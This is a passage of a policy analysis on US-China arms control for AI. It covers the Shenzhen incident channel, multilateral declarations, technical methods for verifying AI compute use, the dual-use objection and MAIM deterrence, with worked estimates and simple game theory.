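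Voice of America noted that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. More than a week later, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how it would work. China's public statements on human control are broader than Bessent's and do not commit its armed forces to any particular rule. The 2024 nuclear statement covered a narrower subject but was firmer, because both sides put it in writing.

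Even a written agreement would give a rival only each side's statement about how it would use AI. Armies generally want commanders to stay in charge whether they plan to attack or defend, so a promise to keep them in charge does little to distinguish hostile states from peaceful ones. A foreign observer who saw a strike could seldom tell how much of the decision a person had made.

American actions that week gave a different impression. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. In the same interview Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and wanted American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence. Bessent saw no contradiction, because rivals can compete over AI and still agree not to let it start a war. But a Chinese official trying to judge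 American intent would probably give more weight to the chip rules, which lose American companies sales, than to a promise that required no sacrifice.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. As of the start of December, neither government had published a text of the Shenzhen agreement or operating rules for the incident channel.

### Declarations among larger groups

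Other governments have tried to agree on AI in larger groups, but often without one or both of the countries that matter most. On 9 November 2026, France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

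Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain will seek agreement on it as president of the G20 in 2027. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China.

Support for the summit declarations on military AI has declined over time. In The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a modest call for responsible use. China declined to endorse a more detailed document in Seoul the following year, and neither country signed at the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries there signed. More than 50 states have endorsed a separate American declaration of 2023 on military AI and autonomy, but China and Russia have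 not.

| Initiative | Who stayed out | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Some capability, if signatories share the outside tests |
| Manchester Compact | Still a proposal | Capability and use, if states disclose risks and incidents |
| American declaration of 2023 | China and Russia | Declared use |
| A Coruña declaration | The United States and China | Declared use |

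A refusal to sign is weak evidence of hostile plans, because many states have harmless reasons for staying out. Trump's administration objects to international regulation in general, and China has objected to rules that it sees as Western. Many members of the Biological Weapons Convention that fail to submit their forms also have harmless reasons.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, but the US government did not. Although a foreign government might learn from outside tests what the companies' models can do, it would have no promise from the US government, which can buy those models.

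### The case against arms control

Two American critics, Dodge and Hochberg (2026), think governments should abandon the whole approach. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, they argue that China would sign an agreement in order to cheat. They write that American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in the most capable models and the chips that run them, so in their view an agreement that slowed everyone on paper would in practice slow only the United States.

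They find little reassurance in history. The victors of the First World War knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce it. The Soviet Union repeatedly broke arms control agreements, while American institutions made the United States comply. Under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, begun in 1953, countries shared nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, but some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

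Dodge and Hochberg's argument about verification is harder to answer. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can draft a legal document, write fraudulent emails and help design proteins, and an inventory would not show which of these it was doing. Dodge and Hochberg therefore call it a category error to treat AI as a kind of weapon that states can count and cap. This fits Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", in which states reach almost no agreements.

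They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China advanced chips, cloud computing, software and skilled people, instead of negotiating. They cite estimates that the West's hold on essential supplies has a half-life of five to ten years, and think strict enforcement could make it ten.

Keeping chips and cloud computing from China depends on some of the monitoring that Dodge and Hochberg consider impossible, because officials have to know where the chips are and who is using them. They describe how badly this works today. Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. If the United States could track computing well enough to enforce a ban, it could also track some of it for an agreement. Proposals to inspect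 data centres rest on this idea, but such tracking would not show what the models were doing.

A policy of denial and speed also carries a risk that the critics overlook. Under the earlier model of preventive war, openly seeking lasting American superiority would make an attack more tempting, because Beijing would be more certain that a decisive and hostile American advantage was coming. Dodge and Hochberg would answer that China's leaders have already made up their minds and that only strength will deter them, in which case reassurance would achieve little.

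### The case for small steps

Supporters of limited measures can accept most of the critics' objections to treaties. An incident channel doesn't limit AI development, so a state can join without slowing down, and a state that cheats gains no lead. If China ignored the channel, the United States would be in roughly the same position as before. Shoker and colleagues made the related point that export controls restrict what a state can obtain but not how it behaves with the technology it already has. China has capable models now, and an accident with one of them could harm Americans regardless of China's chip supply.

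Talks can also help a government that does not trust the other side. The former officials Chow cites thought the safety dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China would also learn about the United States, and might learn more because it is behind. The subject of each meeting therefore matters, since discussing who answers the telephone reveals very little, while exchanging hacking tests could repeat the problem with Atoms for Peace.

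A dishonest state could still abuse the incident channel by calling a deliberate attack an accident, hoping that the victim would wait before responding. The recipient can limit this danger by investigating the caller's claim, repairing its systems at once, and asking for technical records to compare with its own. Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed on any of these steps. Until they do, the channel is most likely to help with accidents that both sides already want to explain.

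## Can inspection show what AI computing is used for?

An incident channel gives a government only the information its rival chooses to report. To check those reports, or any promise about AI, the government needs evidence that its rival does not fully control. Chips are the most promising source because they are harder to hide than the model itself. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips running for months in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, whereas the finished model fits on a few hard drives.

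A state that opened its computing to inspection might hope to prove three claims:

- It has no hidden data centres.
- It has not trained any model that it promised not to train.
- It has not used its computers for weapons work.

Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding a large hidden data centre or a large forbidden training run. It is much harder for them to rule out weapons work, which is what a frightened rival state most wants to know about.

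### Checking a declaration step by step

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and lists the jobs they ran last month. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into four questions. Did the listed jobs happen as described? Did they follow the rules? Did the declared chips do anything else? Does the state have other, undeclared chips? A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever question the inspectors are worst at answering, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check.

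*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a registry of who owns each AI chip and where it is. Inspectors would visit data centres, check the identifiers on a random sample of chips against the registry, and install cameras so that nobody could move chips unnoticed. New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, but millions of chips are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally.

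Chips could also help prove where they are. Servers in known places would send a chip a message and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is close. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, but a state that extracted the key could use a different machine to answer.

Satellites can spot new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but they probably cannot distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. Electricity use gives a rough idea of a data centre's size. Scher and Thiergart equate one megawatt with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the declared data centre should draw around 100 megawatts. A much higher reading would suggest undeclared chips. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation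 or financial modelling.

**Metering the chips.** A meter on the chips' power supply might show how much computing they did, because every operation uses energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this idea on Nvidia's older A100 chips, assuming the operator was trying to cheat. The energy per operation varies with things the operator controls, such as the chip's voltage and the format of the numbers. Inspectors therefore have to allow enough energy for an honest operator who does the declared work inefficiently, which means a cheat can do that work efficiently and use the energy saved for secret computing.

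In the worst case, the meter could not rule out secret work equal to 116% of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because secret work may use a faster number format. One schedule designed to cheat hid work equal to at least 41% of declared capacity. With the tightest extra restrictions, including re-running the declared work under observed conditions, the secret work that the meter could not rule out fell to 5.9%. Even that result holds only if the meter is perfect and the declared work really took place.

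**Recording what the chips did.** Chips with suitable security features could keep signed logs of their own activity, or the two sides could attach recording devices to the network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that takes a time-stamped fingerprint of all the data entering or leaving a cluster of AI computers. The fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the data, so the operator could keep the data secret now but could not later present an altered version without being detected. A forum post, *If you can't trust then verify*, suggests splitting the light in the outgoing fibre-optic cable so that both sides can see everything that leaves the building. It calls the idea a "Glass Perimeter" and says it is still at an early stage.

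Inspectors can check a developer's account of its training by repeating some of the work. Developers regularly save a model's parameters during training. If inspectors have two successive saves and the data the developer used between them, they can repeat that stretch of training and see whether they get the same result. They need to repeat only a sample. If 5% of the declared stretches were false, repeating 60 of them at random would catch at least one about 95% of the time.

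That arithmetic assumes that inspectors recognise a false stretch when they repeat it. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem. The inspectors also need a computer that both sides trust, which may not exist. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) would avoid that need by repeating the work on two sets of machines, one supplied and trusted by each side, and comparing the results.

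**Adding it up.** Finally, the inspectors would calculate how much computing the chips could have done and subtract the jobs they had confirmed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the standard formula:

operations = peak speed × share of peak speed used × time × number of chips

Inspectors can subtract the computing a state has declared from the total its chips have done. If the remainder is too small for a violation, the state passes. The subtraction is difficult because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations, but the chips do 1.5 × 10²⁵. If inspectors accept repetition as the explanation for the difference, a state could hide undeclared work by passing it off as repetition.

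### Which methods are ready?

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. Any one layer, if fully developed, might be enough to verify compliance, and using several would give inspectors a chance to catch what one missed. The table lists the weakness they identify in each layer, alongside Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long comparable methods would take to design and introduce.

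| Layer | What inspectors would get | Main weakness | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Signed records of each chip's work | States may not trust a foreign chip maker | At least 2 years |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data to compare with the declared jobs | The strongest versions need new hardware | 2–5 years |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running | A check that the declared work adds up | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error | 1–5 years |
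| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Conspirators may be few and loyal | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well | Under 1 year |
| National intelligence | Spying, intercepted messages and satellite images | Hard to prove to anyone else | Under 1 year for satellites |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these estimates, which assume political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The estimates date from November 2024. Researchers have since produced more detailed designs, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no systematic test of whether software that recognises AI workloads would work if an operator disguised them.

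Methods that rely on people could therefore start first. Scher and Thiergart suggest offering whistleblowers asylum and holding interviews in neutral places. A large training project employs many people, any of whom might talk, but a small team can run a finished model, so Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably reveal small-scale use. Their scheme covers only work that takes thousands of chips several months.

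### Hidden data centres and forbidden training

Scher and Thiergart would rule out hidden data centres by tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Searching is hard because tens of thousands of data centres already exist, most with few AI chips, and developers are learning to train one model across several distant sites. A search might find a secret site with more than 50,000 chips, but they would not rely on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Its draft treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors would have to monitor many universities and small companies as well as the biggest companies.

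Inspectors also need access to suspicious sites. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, proposes that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection. Under earlier agreements, states rarely used their right to demand an inspection when a great power protected the suspect. With an automatic rule, they would not have to make the accusation themselves, but the rule could not force China or the United States to admit inspectors.

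Large training runs are easier to detect than most uses of AI because thousands of chips have to exchange huge amounts of data for weeks. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. This would make it impractical to train a large model across the groups, but each group could still run a finished model, since the text going in and out needs little capacity. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart think the arrangement could be ready within a year, though better methods of training over slow connections might defeat it.

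A state that accepted slow connections would give good evidence that it was not training a large new model in that building. But it could still run the models it already had, and that would be enough to look for flaws in a foreign power grid.

Smaller projects would be harder for inspectors to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that AI research needs relatively few chips and leaves fewer physical traces than the activities that earlier treaties covered. Any limit on training also becomes less useful as methods improve, because developers can get a more capable model from the same number of operations.

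### What an unexplained 5% could do

The declared data centre shows how much a small gap in the accounts can matter. Suppose each of its 100,000 chips can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that speed on average. In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they do

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

Now suppose the inspectors can explain 95% of this. The remaining 5% is about 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

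The unexplained 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations are too few to train a new frontier model from scratch. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about 20 times the unexplained amount. Still, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, and both models were close to the frontier in 2025. A state that hid 5% every month would also accumulate 10²⁶ operations in less than two years.

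Running a finished model takes far less computing. To produce one token, a model does roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter that is active. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and the unexplained computing could generate

5.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹³ tokens

or some 26 trillion. This ignores the additional work that long texts require. It also assumes that the chips are as efficient at generating text as at the declared work, which is usually too generous. Scher and Thiergart explain that chips often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when they generate tokens. At a tenth of the efficiency, the same chip time would produce 2.6 trillion tokens.

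A model typically used 73 million tokens to break into AISI's hardest simulated network. At that rate, 26 trillion tokens would be enough for about 350,000 attacks, and 2.6 trillion for about 35,000. These attack counts are rough, because the models in AISI's test may have more than 100 billion active parameters. Even if the counts are ten times too high, a gap that looks small in the inspectors' accounts could contain enough computing for a very large espionage campaign.

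To rule out a single such attack under the more efficient assumption, inspectors would have to explain all but about one part in seven million of the month's computing. The best result in Kimpson and colleagues' study, 5.9% of the chips' full capacity, would leave about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained, three times as many as in the example.

### Why weapons work is the hardest to rule out

Better meters would leave less computing unaccounted for, but even a complete account would not show that nobody had done weapons work. Inspectors could re-run a job to confirm that a model had reviewed some router software, but this would not tell them whether the customer then repaired the routers or broke into them.

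Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors distinguished permitted missiles from forbidden ones by measuring the neutrons they gave off, which caused little disruption. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that AI has no comparable measurement that independent experts could make and agree on. An AI chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is used to design a vaccine or a weapon.

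In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage also writes that externally visible signals alone probably cannot show whether computing serves civilian or military purposes. He has some hope for combining hardware and software checks. For example, a special chip might confirm that certain properties of an AI system had not changed, while auditors examined the software more directly. That would help with a rule inspectors can test, such as "this model must always refuse to design pathogens", but a rule such as "this model must not help the army" is harder to turn into a test.

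Inspectors would also have to know about every running copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart make this a condition for checking whether anyone is using the model to make weapons, and every known copy would then need the agreed oversight. The most practical approach is to keep the model's parameters in a few closely guarded data centres, but this cannot work for models with open weights, which any army can download.

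Baker and colleagues include limits on military AI among the rules that inspectors might verify, such as a ban on training large models with weapons data. But they add that small models, which their scheme does not cover, may often be enough for narrow military tasks, so a state could obey the ban and still build a good targeting system.

### Inspectors who learn too much

Letting inspectors see more, including the code, the requests and the answers, would help, but it would reveal some of the most valuable secrets that an AI company or an army has. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may expose the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later war. In Daley's account of their argument, the problem is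 worst when spying from a distance is not enough and inspectors have to enter sites used for both permitted and forbidden work.

According to Daley, a foreign inspector at a large AI data centre might learn more than whether the state had obeyed a limit on training. The inspector might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Even a list of addresses has military value, because data centres are possible targets for a preventive attack. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger.

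To limit what inspections expose, Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations and from computers that do other work. An inspector coming to count chips would then not pass a submarine dock, for example. A state could do this cheaply, before agreeing to any inspections. However, it would not keep military work out of civilian data centres, because an officer hundreds of kilometres away can send requests to one.

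### Three inspections or seven

Daley uses the talks on banning nuclear tests to illustrate the politics of access. Early in 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the United States asked for seven. The Americans wanted to visit sites where an apparent earthquake might have been a test, while the Soviets feared that the visitors would spy. They also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

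Three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific results. American opponents of a complete ban argued that the Soviets could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on geology, the difficulty of digging the cavity and what other traces the work would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters chose the least favourable. Daley expects the same argument over AI, in which someone will present every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that inspection is useless.

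Better technology could help settle such disputes, but Daley argues that it can also make agreement harder. A rival with better analytical tools needs fewer visits but can infer more from each one. Records of when chips are busy may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and the rival can store them to study with future AI. The host therefore allows less access, which leaves the rival with more doubts. Domestic critics use those doubts to demand stricter inspections, which make the host more worried about spying.

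Making inspectors more capable can make an agreement impossible. Suppose a rival needs at least five visits a year to feel safe, and the host will accept up to seven. They can agree on six. Then new software lets the rival manage with four, but the host is alarmed by what the software can reveal and will now accept only three.

Daley is reasoning about how states might behave and gives no case in which AI has already had this effect. The missile limits of the early 1970s are evidence against it, since the two governments agreed on them once the Americans no longer needed inspections. Much depends on whether the improvement lets a rival monitor from outside. Satellites made that possible for missile silos, but the most informative evidence about AI is still inside the building.

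Daley's main remedy is to build what he calls filterability into the system from the start. The equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Experts should test how much information leaks when a rival asks many questions and combines the answers with other intelligence. Daley also wants both sides to agree in advance on which cheating methods inspectors must be able to catch. Independent groups would repeat the tests and publish the uncertainty in the results, so that opponents could not invent a new technical objection whenever a deal was close.

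Daley would add quick challenge procedures and penalties that grow with the offence, such as more inspections or a temporary loss of market access. The procedures must be quick because detecting a forbidden training run prevents nothing once the developer has copied the finished model. He expects all this to slow the cycle of suspicion but not to end it. The plan also requires both governments to want an agreement, and a state that thinks its lead could become permanent may prefer to give its rival no warning.

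### Revealing only the answer

Some researchers are trying to weaken the trade-off through minimal disclosure, in which a check reveals the answer to an agreed question and as little else as possible. Confidential testing of a model inside secure hardware works on the same principle. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that such tools could make agreements on AI credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets.

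*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes one design. An AI auditor works inside a sealed part of a computer, where it can read a company's private code, and an outside inspector sends it questions. The system limits the number of questions so that the inspector cannot piece the code together from the answers. By the paper's calculation, a session can leak only about 80 bits, roughly what a computer uses to store ten letters. In trials the auditor distinguished code that met the requirements from code that did not.

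A limit of 80 bits per session protects very well against copying a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and extracting them all would take about 140 billion sessions, even at four bits each. The limit gives much less protection to short secrets, such as whether the navy rents a particular data centre, which a single bit can reveal. An agreement would therefore have to restrict which questions inspectors may ask as well as how many. Daley mentions another study that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he cautions that success in such tasks does not show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

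An AI auditor might eventually help show whether a model is being used for weapons work. It could read every request to the model and report only how many broke the rules, so that no foreigner saw a customer's data. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that AI could do this kind of confidential checking within one to four years, if developers could make it trustworthy and hard to fool. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as weapons work, and then on an auditor. *Agentic Witnessing* offers a choice between a small open model that stays inside the sealed hardware and a stronger model whose operator must be trusted with some of the data. Neither China nor the United States is likely to send such data to a company from the other country.

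The auditor would also see only the computers a state had declared. Armed forces would probably insist on keeping some of their computers outside the system. A rival could then learn that a civilian data centre had done no weapons work all year, while the army ran a copy of the data centre's AI model in a building that no inspector could enter.

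## Does any signal survive when one model serves both peace and war?

Even if inspectors could enter every building, including the army's, and found only civilian work, a rival would still know that the same models could help plan an attack the same day. According to the general-capability objection, a state therefore cannot prove peaceful intent by revealing what its models can do, or even what they have done so far.

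### The case that no signal survives

An air force planning strikes and a company planning deliveries can send their requests to the same AI model, so a state that wants to use AI for war does not need a separate one. A bomb programme, by contrast, has to enrich uranium well beyond the level that most power stations use, and inspectors can measure the difference.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions, including ease of verification and barriers to entry, and ranks AI worst on all eight. It describes military and civilian AI as "identical technologies with different deployment contexts" and concludes that states cannot restrict one while permitting the other. That conclusion is too sweeping, because some military AI is specialised, such as software that recognises submarines by their sound. But a state with something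 to hide could avoid specialised systems and make do with a general model.

A state can switch a model from civilian to military work in almost no time. For uranium, analysts estimate a breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough bomb-grade material for one weapon. Public estimates for Iran have ranged from about a year under the limits of the 2015 nuclear agreement to a few weeks or less after Iran exceeded them. Building a usable bomb would take longer.

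The comparable figure for AI is conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a declared civilian capability to weapons use. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to cut the time needed to convert civilian systems, such as delivery drones, from months to hours, because developers can retrain the software for new tasks. A general model may not need retraining, since its user can type a different instruction.

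The time a state needs to convert a civilian technology to military use limits how much warning inspectors can give. If a state needs 90 days to make bomb material and inspectors visit every 30 days, they should discover the attempt with at least 60 days to spare. If the state needs only a minute, even inspectors stationed permanently on site would notice the misuse only after it had begun.

Limits on a model also do not cover inventions it has already helped to produce. Suppose a model refuses all weapons work but helps engineers design a lighter battery and a more sensitive camera. An army can put both into an attack drone without using the model. Patell and Guest warn that extending a foreclosure guarantee to such inventions might prevent the model from doing useful science. They consider chips that would stop models from acquiring threatening abilities, but the designers of those chips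 think the technology may take several years. Even a model without those abilities could contribute to research that an army found useful.

Finally, the next model may not have the same limit. Developers already use AI to help build new models, and each time they build one, they could lose the limit by accident or drop it on purpose. If a limit had a 95% chance of surviving each new generation, it would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten. Requiring each model to pass the limit on to its successor might prevent this, but Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suspects that the United States would be reluctant to accept such a binding constraint.

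### AI on Vaynman and Volpe's two dimensions

AI does badly on both dimensions in Vaynman and Volpe's theory. Its distinguishability is low because military and civilian AI can use the same chips and training. Deployment is the only stage with much to observe, for example if an army keeps its models on isolated networks.

Integration is a problem because banks, hospitals, spy agencies and armies all use AI, so an inspection thorough enough to find forbidden work would also expose a great deal of permitted work. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in the dead zone and call proposals to copy the IAEA for general models "fundamentally flawed". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, applies the same two dimensions and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

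Vaynman and Volpe think states could deliberately make military and civilian AI easier to tell apart. Governments' past choices had that effect on missiles and space rockets, though not by design. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would put digital watermarks on military AI, run it on separate hardware and require it to reach decisions in ways that people can check. Countries that wanted the members' military technology or protection would have to follow the same rules. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to large markets.

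A watermark would identify a system as military, but an unmarked system could still be military. A state could cheat most simply by sending military requests to an unmarked commercial model, or by running a copy of it on undeclared computers. The cartel's rules would be more useful for software inside a missile or drone, because inspectors could examine it along with the weapon. The rules might also make cheating harder to organise. Once an army normally used separate systems, its own staff would be suspicious of an order to use civilian ones in secret, and one of them might report it.

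### Where ideas become weapons

The best reply to the general-capability objection is that turning a model's answer into a weapon takes much more work. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives the example of a model that produces brilliant ideas for a swarm of drones. Someone still has to build factories, organise production and settle thousands of small questions on which people disagree. The armed forces then have to learn to use the drones. A rival that cannot judge a state's intent from the model can watch what the state builds with the model's help.

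CNAS makes a similar argument about power in general. A state with human-level AI would have to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and it would sometimes fail. The time it takes to turn an idea into a usable weapon is therefore what matters to a rival, and this varies greatly by type of weapon.

| Weapon | What AI might speed up | What the state still has to do | Signs before use |
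|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Design and targeting | Obtain uranium or plutonium, and build warheads and missiles | Many |
| Conventional | Design, targeting and coordination | Manufacture weapons, try them out and train troops | Several, though civilian equipment can hide some |
| Biological | Design of a pathogen | Grow it and find a way to spread it | Few |
| Cyber | Finding flaws and writing exploits | Get into the target's systems | Almost none |

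**Nuclear weapons.** AI might help engineers design a better centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, but they would still need to build the centrifuges and feed them uranium. Inspectors can count the uranium without knowing what software the engineers used. ABACC, the joint inspectorate of Argentina and Brazil, could therefore do much the same work even if both countries had the best models. But better centrifuges would shorten the breakout time and fit into a smaller building.

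**Conventional weapons.** An army preparing an invasion needs large numbers of weapons and has to move them into position. But AI may make the weapons harder to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe imagine a crewless cargo ship steered by AI. A navy could add missile launchers to it, and it would still look like any other cargo ship. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan both claimed, fighters quickly armed commercial drones.

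A software update can also improve a missile without changing its appearance, so a rival that counts missiles may not learn how well they work. Fearon guesses, somewhat reassuringly, that better surveillance and targeting would help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground.

A laboratory that uses AI to discover drugs could also use it to design a biological weapon, with no change that outsiders could see. Fearon notes that making and delivering a biological agent on an industrial scale is difficult, and easier to detect than designing one. A highly infectious agent that spread by itself would remove much of that difficulty, though experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective one. States also have reason to be cautious, since an epidemic could reach their own people. An attacker might vaccinate its population first, which outsiders could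 notice, but a country that feared an attack might do the same.

**Cyber weapons.** An exploit is just code, so a state can practise using it on a private copy of the target's network. AISI's simulated company network shows how realistic such a rehearsal can be. The victim may discover an intruder before damage occurs, but an intruder who came to spy looks much like one who came to switch off the power. The reply to the general-capability objection therefore largely fails for cyberattacks.

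But it fails less completely if the rival's main fear is conquest. Fearon expects that a cyberattack on a country's military command systems would have only a temporary effect. An attacker that wanted to disarm the country would have to follow up with missiles or troops prepared in advance. He adds that if both sides are good at hacking, neither can be sure its own systems will work in a war, which makes starting one riskier. A sudden advantage on one side would have the opposite effect.

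Watching what a state builds is therefore most informative about invasions and nuclear attacks, and least informative about the kind of attack that today's models already help with. Its value also depends on weapons production staying slow. If AI and robots cut the time to produce a new weapon from five years to one, rivals would get much less warning. Fearon suspects that the most important military use of AI may be to make weapons factories far more efficient, but he thinks this will depend more on politics and organisation than on the models.

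### Can a state ever trust a rival with superintelligence?

Others doubt that there would be time to watch factories. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by means ranging from interfering with training to destroying data centres.

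Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend AI deterrence against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that states cannot trust a rival that alone has superintelligence, and that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use it peacefully. In their view, a state could turn a small lead into a huge one by letting AI carry out AI research without human help. It might then develop and produce new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps even overcome nuclear deterrence. They think rivals could stop this because data centres are large and hot, laboratories have weak security, and chip supplies are easy to disrupt.

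Patell and Guest object that this argument overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. The earlier model of preventive attack showed that this trust doesn't have to be complete. But Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was sure that America would gain a decisive advantage and that America wanted to use it, which narrows the disagreement. Hendrycks and Khoja are most persuasive about such a rival.

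The rival may also be reassured by American interests, even if it distrusts American promises. Delaney points out that a decisive advantage would let the United States win a conflict with China, but fighting would still take resources away from a booming economy and end profitable trade, and any surviving Chinese missiles could hit American cities. However, he also notes that the United States has sometimes overthrown governments that opposed it, and that ordinary international pressure would no longer restrain it.

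Delaney also estimates how likely MAIM is to work as its supporters expect. He sees about a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives MAIM about a 25% chance of working. The figures are his own judgements, but they show that someone can take the danger of preventive attack seriously and still think MAIM will probably fail.

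A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project still needs to reassure that rival. Hendrycks and Khoja discuss an objection from RAND researchers that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. If so, the threat gives the rival little reason to stop. The rival would have more reason if the threatening state promised to limit its own AI too, but it would have to decide whether to believe that promise. Hendrycks and Khoja accept part of this objection, since they want inspections and agreed limits to support the threat. They see deterrence as the pressure that would get states to accept such agreements.

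RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to show why sabotage is tempting. In its simplest model, the United States and China each choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Their economies grow fastest if both cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage.

Some invented numbers show how the future can change that choice. Suppose each state gains 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gains 4 and its victim gains nothing. Sabotage then pays better by 1 whatever the other state does. But if they face the same choice again and again, and a single act of sabotage ends cooperation for good, restraint pays as long as the chance of another round is above one in three:

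3 ÷ (1 − p) > 4 + p ÷ (1 − p), which is true when p > 1/3

Here p is the chance that the game continues after each round. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain permanent control will estimate that p is close to zero and have little reason to hold back. If it expects the two countries to remain rivals for decades, it has much more to lose by starting a campaign of sabotage.

### Staying vulnerable to each other

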